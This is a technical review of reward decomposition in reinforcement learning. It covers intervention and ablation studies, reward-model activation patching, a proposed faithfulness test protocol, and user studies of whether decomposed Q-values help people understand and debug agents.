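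One plot tracks influence along a single episode of one agent in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, an obstacle course for a two-legged robot. The forward component dominated the falling penalty except at two points. At the first, the agent was in danger of falling into a pit, and forward progress dominated again after it regained its balance. At the second, the agent got stuck and the penalty dominated for the rest of the plot, which was interpreted as the agent preferring standing to falling when it can't move forward. Plotting influence this way is a sensible method for finding moments worth watching, and the pit example gives some reason to trust it. But the plot is only an illustration, because it covers a single episode and the people interpreting it could see what happened.

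If such a plot shows one component with more than half of the influence in a state, the actor's action is not at an interior peak of the critic's composite value. The action may be at the limit of the allowed range, where the slope need not be zero. The actor may also not have caught up with the critic, or the bonus for randomness may have pulled its preferred action away from the peak.

### Changing a weight during training

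The metric was more convincing as a guide earlier in training. On the obstacle course, the falling penalty at first had much more influence than forward progress, and the order reversed as the agents improved. The forward value was also close to zero at first, so the agents neither moved forward nor predicted that they would. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was keeping the agents from exploring, which led to the experiment in which they gradually raised its weight.

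The published schedule is

$$w_{\text{failure}}(t)=\tanh\big(0.0004\,(t-100)\big)$$

once *t*, the number of updates, has passed 100. The paper says that this brings the weight close to 1 after a million updates. Taken literally, the formula gives 0.96 after about 5,000. It fits the description if *t* counts blocks of 100 updates, in which case the weight would still have been around 0.64 after 200,000. That matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, because the researchers measured the gain in forward progress over those first 200,000 updates, in ten runs for each condition.

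This experiment is the closest the paper comes to a causal test, since the researchers changed part of the reward calculation and compared the agents' behavior. It is weaker evidence for the influence metric, because it confirmed a single prediction. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also lowered the weight of a component with little influence and found no effect.

The paper also reports that forward progress dominates the influence plot from early on when the schedule is in use. This is partly automatic, because a component's gradient influence is proportional to its weight. Cutting the weight to a hundredth cuts the influence to a hundredth at the same action, before the agent has learned anything different. The evidence that the schedule affected learning is how far the robots walked.

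For a greedy agent that has finished training, no experiment is needed to find the weight at which its choice would flip. If the weight of component *c* is multiplied by *k*, the margin *m* becomes $m+(k-1)\Delta_c$, which reaches zero at

$$k^{*}=1-\frac{m}{\Delta_c}.$$

The delivery robot's short route leads by 3, with an RDX of +5 for speed, +2 for battery and −4 for safety. The robot switches to the long route if the weight on speed falls below 0.4 times its present value, or if the weight on safety rises above 1.75 times its present value. This only partly answers the safety engineer's question of whether a larger penalty would keep the robot out of the yard, because it assumes the robot keeps its present driving habits. After retraining with the larger penalty, the robot might learn to cross the yard slowly and keep using the short route.

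For the battery component, *k*\* is −0.5. Deleting the component doesn't change the route, but reversing its sign does, so an agent's choice of route can be sensitive to a component that isn't necessary for that choice.

### Retraining with part of the reward removed or reversed

Researchers have recently run interventions of this kind in language-model training, though without Q-values to compare them with. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains a language model, Qwen3-4B, to use software tools over several steps, with a reward made up of five terms. The researchers retrained the model with each term set to zero in turn, using 350 updates of the GRPO algorithm each time, and scored each retrained model on three benchmarks.

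Every term mattered on at least one benchmark. Removing the term for tool names lowered the score on a benchmark of multi-turn tool calls by 6.0 points. Removing the term for the arguments passed to the tools lowered the score on another benchmark by 4.2 points but raised the multi-turn score. The paper attributes the rise to the model calling tools more aggressively when poor arguments aren't penalised. That is plausible, but counting the calls would be better evidence than the score. Benchmark scores measure only how well a model does, and two models can get the same score with different actions. Removing one term at a time would also miss the influence of any two terms that can substitute for each other.

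*LocusRL* (2026), which studies language models trained to play competitive games, reversed the sign of a reward term instead of removing the term. Training included a reward for the game's result and a dense reward, which a set of rules awards during play. In a control experiment with three random seeds, the researchers changed only the sign of the dense reward and kept the same starting model. After 100 training steps, the reversed sign had severely damaged performance in every seed. However, training with the dense reward at its original sign did no better than training on the final result alone.

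A reward component can therefore strongly influence a learner without measurably benefiting it. Reversing the sign of the dense reward harmed the model's performance, but the model reached the same level without that reward. A designer who saw only the harm from the reversal might mistakenly conclude that the dense reward was essential to the model's skill.

### An exact sum that did not predict interventions

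The strongest warning against inferring causes from the terms of a sum comes from a different kind of network, the reward model. It learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and developers use its score as the reward in training. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for examining reward models and tests whether the parts that contribute most to the score also have the largest effect when one intervenes on them.

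The two reward models in the study, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 32 layers, and each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes it further. Every block adds its output to a running vector, and the score is a weighted sum of the entries in the final vector. The score can therefore be split exactly into one contribution per block, plus a part from the input and a constant:

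$$r=w^{\top}h_{\text{embed}}+\sum_{\ell}\big(w^{\top}\mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}+w^{\top}\mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big)+b.$$

Nadaf tested each block's influence with activation patching. He ran the model on the better of two answers, replaced one block's output with its output on the worse answer, let the later layers recompute, and recorded how much the score changed. He did this for all 64 blocks and compared their ranking by contribution with their ranking by patching effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

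| Quality tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLP blocks made the largest contributions (5.60 for the last one), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLP blocks (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09) had the largest effects.

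The evidence is limited because the table comes from only six runs. Nadaf used about 695 pairs of answers per model for other analyses, but only one pair per quality for this one. Patching every block takes about half an hour per pair. He describes the individual numbers as point estimates. ArmoRM has 19 objectives, which it combines differently for each prompt, but the software uses the average of their directions. For ArmoRM, the sum therefore exactly equals an approximation of the score.

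He explains the result for the last blocks by saying that the network is redundant, so parallel paths compensate when one block changes. This can't be right for the last MLP block, because only a normalisation step comes after it and no later block could compensate. If the ranking used each block's contribution to a single answer, a block could contribute 5.60 to both answers, and swapping one output for the other would then change nothing. Ranking blocks that way would be the same mistake as ranking the robot's components by their values when a 50-point battery cost applies to both routes. If the ranking used the difference between the answers, the near-zero effect of the last block is hard to explain.

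The early blocks are easier to understand. Changing the first layer's output changes the input to every later layer, but the sum includes only what the first layer adds directly to the final vector.

Whether Nadaf's result applies to Q-values depends on where the intervention takes place. A greedy agent's component values are the last step before the choice, and none of them feeds into another, so deleting one from the sum has exactly the effect that the RDX implies. The result applies to interventions further back. Component values often come from one network with shared layers, so altering a feature in those layers can change several of them at once. The speed value also depends on later decisions that the safety value helped to determine, so a change to the safety reward reaches the speed value through retraining. In both cases the parts feed into each other, and an exact sum at the end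 doesn't reveal the effect of changing one of them.

### Effects on a policy and effects on value

When the policy is a separate network, an intervention can change the agent's action probabilities without changing the predicted value, or vice versa. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues compared these two changes directly in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied agents' effects on one another instead of reward components, but a test of component values needs the same comparison.

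One study applied several agents' moves one at a time. After each move, it recomputed the other agents' action probabilities and the critics' values, and credited the changes in both to the agent that had moved. One of its measures for the policies is certainty, which is high when an agent strongly prefers one action. The aim was to test whether the change in the policies could stand in for the change in value when no critic is available.

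In a game where agents must surround an apple before they can pick it up, changes in the agents' certainty about what to do roughly matched changes in their value. When one agent took its place below the apple, the others became more certain where to go, and every agent's value rose. But in a game of tag, the prey became more certain what to do as predators approached, presumably to flee, while its value fell. The same kind of change in a policy can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in value.

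In simulated football, the two measures did not match closely either. On average, neither teammates nor opponents had a noticeable effect on the value or certainty of the player with the ball, although that player's action probabilities changed a great deal. Some of this difference may come from averaging over 50 matches, because positive and negative changes in value can cancel out, while the measure of change in the probabilities is never negative. Selmonaj and colleagues judge the agreement in all of these games mainly by comparing plots.

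Their method builds on *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), which found that Shapley values of an agent's policy explain its decisions but not its performance, and that Shapley values of its value function explain neither. A study of reward components should therefore record how an intervention changes the action or the action probabilities, and treat changes in value as a separate result.

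### A test protocol

These pieces can be combined into a test of whether an RDX is faithful:

1. Choose the states before looking at any explanation, at random from the trained agent's own episodes. Put reward terms with the same purpose into one group, so that the result doesn't depend on how the designer split them.
2. Compute the RDX against every rival action. Write down which components, alone or in combination, it implies the agent needs in order to choose as it does.
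3. Delete each component and each pair of components from the sum, leave the rest of the agent unchanged, and record the new action.
4. Train new agents without each component and each pair, with several random seeds. Train the same number of control agents on the full reward.
5. Put all the agents in the same states and compare their actions with the predictions from step 2.

For a greedy agent with a few actions, step 3 is arithmetic and always agrees with the RDX. It is still useful for checking the MSX because it shows when a stated reason, such as the robot's punctuality, was not necessary. With continuous actions, the researcher can evaluate the critic once on a large sample of actions, then add up the component values that remain after each deletion. Testing all 1,023 possible deletions for the ten component values of SAC-D's lander requires no further use of the network.

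If the agent has a separate actor, deleting a component value after training doesn't change the agent's actions. The researcher can instead freeze the critic, remove the component from the sum and continue training a copy of the actor on the remaining sum. A second copy, trained for as long on the full sum, shows how much the actor would have changed anyway.

The controls in step 4 are essential because agents trained on identical rewards can act differently. Suppose control robots disagree with the original in 12% of states, robots trained without the battery reward in 13%, and robots trained without the speed reward in 45%. Only removing the speed reward clearly had an effect. The number of seeds matters for the same reason. *LocusRL* compares two training methods and reports differences of 10, 20 and 0 percentage points from three seeds, with 20 games for each method and seed. Chance alone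 could produce gaps of that size with so few games.

In the last step, the researcher should check how often retrained robots switch routes in states where the RDX implies that they would switch without the speed reward, and how often they switch in states where it implies that they wouldn't. If the two rates are the same, the RDX doesn't help predict the effect of changing the reward, however well it describes the sum. The comparison should also use only states that the retrained agents reach themselves. A robot that has learned to avoid the yard has had no practice there, so its actions there are close to arbitrary.

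Training time for these tests is moderate on the simulated tasks in this literature. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC-D ran about 142 updates per second, so a million updates take roughly two hours. With four reward components, there are 11 configurations to train: the full reward, four with one component deleted and six with two deleted. Ten seeds of each make 110 runs, or about nine days on one machine. The version of SAC-D that performed best ran 26 updates per second and would need about seven weeks.

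As of October 2026, no published study appears to have carried out all of these steps on one agent. MacGlashan and colleagues had the component values and ran one intervention on a weight, but didn't compare retrained agents with an RDX. *Synthesize and Reward* and *LocusRL* retrained their models with altered rewards but had no RDX to test. Lu and colleagues had the RDX for Gopher and inferred the gopher's influence from the size of its entry. It is therefore still unknown how often removing the component identified by an RDX would change a retrained agent's action.

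## Do decomposed Q-values help people understand a policy?

A chart of component values might help people understand an agent whether or not the values cause its actions. Several research groups have tested this by showing such charts to volunteers. They measured how well people described the agent, predicted its next action or ranked its priorities, and how satisfied people were with the explanation.

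### Describing and predicting an agent

Anderson and colleagues tested explanations with their simplified strategy game, in which the agent controls a tank. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The first group saw only the game and the agent's moves. The second also saw reward bars, a chart of the component values for each possible action. The third instead saw a saliency map for each component value, with bright spots on the parts of the input that matter most. The fourth saw both. All participants worked through the same 14 decisions, predicting each attack before seeing the agent's move and any explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent worked in their own words, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

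People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points on a scale where 100 is full credit, or about 0.74 standard deviations. Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The corresponding gain for saliency maps was about 0.31 standard deviations and was not significant (p = 0.086).

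People who saw bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps, with an effect size of 0.54, according to *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

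The prediction results were more mixed. Accuracy varied widely from decision to decision, and no group improved with practice. At three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with none were the most accurate. The bars seemed to help when an enemy tank was on the map. The agent ignored tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, and the two groups with bars predicted best at all three decisions with a tank. But at the hardest of these, only 19 people were right. Thirteen of them had seen bars, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the bars about one time in twelve.

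The chart's labels may explain this advantage just as well as its values do. The six reward types cover forts, towns and cities but not tanks, so a participant could have worked out from the labels alone that attacking a tank earned the agent little.

### Ranking an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different reward functions and asked people what each agent cared about. For each pair of reward components, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent prioritised or that it was indifferent, and were scored on the share of answers they got right. One study used a highway driving simulator and had 127 participants after screening, and the other used Ms. Pac-Man and had 159.

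Each study divided participants into four groups. Half saw reward bars, and independently, half saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-value. The rest saw scenes sampled at random from the agent's behaviour. The bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars gave no significant overall gain.

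The two did seem to complement each other when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with both aids judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random scenes, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS and 18% for random scenes alone. Guessing among the three answers would be right about 33% of the time. The confidence intervals are wide, and the interval for both aids overlaps the one for bars with random scenes.

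*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) compared the bars with videos made by a method called COViz. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, lets the policy continue for seven more steps, and shows the result next to what the agent actually did. Participants again judged which of two reward components a driving agent prioritized.

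| What participants saw | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and COViz videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Summary of behaviour only | 0.31 | – |

In Study 1, each person saw one kind of explanation. The test statistic implies that a random participant who saw bars and videos would outscore a random participant who saw only bars about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. In Study 2, everyone saw all three kinds and always saw the combination last, so practice may account for some of its advantage.

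Amitai and colleagues describe the scores for bars alone and videos alone as better than random. That is right if participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, but their sample question offers only two options, and random guessing between them would score 0.5 on average.

The combination helped most with an agent whose rewards for changing lanes and for driving in the right-most lane were correlated, since a car must change lanes to get there. Correlated components are therefore hard for both people and the formal methods to tell apart. A video can help because it shows whether the car stays in the right-most lane once it arrives.

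### Could these scores expose an unfaithful explanation?

The highway studies took the correct answers from the reward function, so their scores measure whether people can recover the designer's reward from the display. Volunteers shown the component values of the robot that picks its route by tossing a coin could therefore get full marks for ranking its priorities. Printing the reward function would show people the designer's reward better than any chart.

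In Ms. Pac-Man, the size of a reward is a poor guide to what the agent pursues, because the maze contains so many ordinary pills. Septon and colleagues therefore determined the correct answers by observing each agent's Q-values and actions over several games. This reflects the agent more closely than reward sizes do, but participants who saw Q-value bars had the same kind of data that was used to determine the correct answers. They also saw bars only for the chosen action, so they couldn't work out a reward difference explanation (RDX). The obvious strategy was to name the component with the longest bar, even though that component may not have affected the agent's choice.

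The highway charts also omitted the 3-point crash penalty, though they had a component for each of the three positive rewards. A crash lowers those three values too, because it ends the episode, but no participant could have read "to avoid a crash" off the chart.

Participants' descriptions are not a much better test. Anderson and colleagues scored them mainly against four things the designers wanted the agent to do: act consistently, maximise its score, attack enemies instead of friends, and prefer large, healthy targets. The best-scoring participant wrote that the agent attacked the largest base to take damage, because a longer life would eventually force it to attack its allies. One could test this causal claim by deleting the friendly-damage values from the sum and checking whether the agent still chose the largest base, but the study didn't include this test.

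Asking people to predict an agent's actions at least tests their beliefs against what the agent does, but people can be right for the wrong reason. At the sixth decision, a participant who had seen no explanations correctly predicted which enemy the agent would attack, choosing it because it had the lowest health. Another, who had seen both explanations, reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and predicted wrongly. By the researchers' rubric, the second participant understood the agent better.

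Satisfaction ratings are the least informative measure of understanding. In the first COViz study, the group that saw only a summary of behaviour gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but had the lowest score. None of the differences in satisfaction was significant. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of bars and videos last, although participants did best with it.

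Recent work is moving towards harder questions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking people which change to the state would make the policy act differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 people that tested whether explanations helped them recognise why an agent had failed. The explanations did not use reward decomposition, but asking about causes is the right kind of test. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) stays closer to the ranking studies, since it evaluates explanations by whether people can identify the agent's goal.

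An equivalent test for component values would show people the delivery robot's RDX and ask which route it would take without the speed values, or after retraining without the speed reward. The researchers would score the answers against robots altered in these ways. Another group should see a different but equally exact decomposition of the same reward, with some terms moved from "safety" to "speed". If the groups named different causes for the same behaviour, their answers would depend on the labels as well as the agent.

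### Are component values more faithful than saliency maps?

Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition has an advantage over saliency maps because the agent learns the component values during training, so they reflect its true decision-making. Researchers make saliency maps after training, and the maps may not match what the agent learned.

This argument holds for the greedy agents in their own studies and for the agent of Anderson and colleagues. But it depends on the agent using the values when it acts, and learning them during training doesn't guarantee that. SAC-D also learns its component values during training, but its actor chooses actions without them. The argument fails altogether for CrystalBox, which fits a predictor to a finished controller.

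Even for Septon and colleagues' agents, the values are faithful in a limited sense. The bars showed the numbers that Pac-Man used to choose its actions, but those numbers did not necessarily predict its future score well. The agents learned them with the HRA rule, so a value can include rewards that the agent will never collect. The instructions, however, told participants that Pac-Man tries to predict its future total score.

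Component values show the rewards an agent expects, while saliency maps show which parts of the input affect a number the agent computes. In the tank game, all eight people who noticed the agent's exaggerated fear of harming its allies had seen bars showing component values. Ten of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps.

There are good reasons to distrust saliency maps, though. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use the maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to explore an agent, not to explain it. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. *Attention Trajectories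 as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory, and tries to improve on it with behavioural experiments.

Exact component values can also lead to a wrong explanation once somebody puts them into words. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up cubes of preferred colours, with one component for colour and one for shape. The arm acts on the sum. They turned the values into charts, template sentences and answers from ChatGPT, and call the results easy for people to understand, but they tested no participants. One of their examples has three candidate objects:

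| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: a blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A: a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B: a red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

In their simpler explanation, the component with the highest value for the chosen action is the one that contributed most, and here that is colour. Colour did decide the choice over B. But the runner-up was A, which has a higher colour value than the chosen cube, and the robot preferred the chosen cube to A because of shape.

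The prompt given to ChatGPT also contains an error. It lists the shape difference between the chosen cube and A as −0.09, but the values give +0.09. With the wrong sign, the robot's choice appears worse than A in both components. The printed exchange includes no question about A, and ChatGPT's answers to the other questions read smoothly, so a user who saw only those answers could not have noticed the error.

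### Finding faults in a reward function

Someone debugging an agent can often use component values without knowing whether they cause its actions. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point each time it picks up a parcel and 10 points when it delivers one, and it learns to stay at the depot and pick up the same parcel repeatedly. Its composite value might be 30, which looks healthy. The component values would be 30 for pickups and 0 for deliveries, and the designer would see the problem immediately. The component values would be just as useful for this if a separate actor chose the robot's actions without using them.

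The designer could also find this fault by watching the robot or by adding up its rewards per component. Learned values add forecasts for actions the robot rejects. If leaving the depot is worth 5 for pickups and 10 for deliveries, the designer can see that leaving is worth only half as much as the trick, and roughly how much the reward has to change. However, these forecasts have to be accurate, and they are hardest to check for rejected actions.

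Component values can also reveal faults in learning. The positive values for penalties in Lunar Lander were obviously wrong from their sign alone, whether or not they had affected any action. But non-experts can easily miss a fault visible on the chart. Only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw reward bars in the tank game noticed the agent's aversion to harming its allies.

Practitioners may need help too. In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 55% of participants who saw only the reward functions did no better than chance at choosing ones that would improve the policy. The reported percentages are consistent with only 11 participants, three of whom chose perfectly without help. Most preferred having a score for how well each reward function matched the intended behaviour, along with a visual display. The study shows that reading a reward function is hard, but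 it didn't test whether decomposing its value would make that easier.

Component values can reveal a fault in the reward, but the designer has to retrain the policy to find out whether a fix works. If the designer of the parcel-juggling robot cuts the pickup reward, the retrained robot might start delivering parcels, or it might find another way to earn reward without delivering them.
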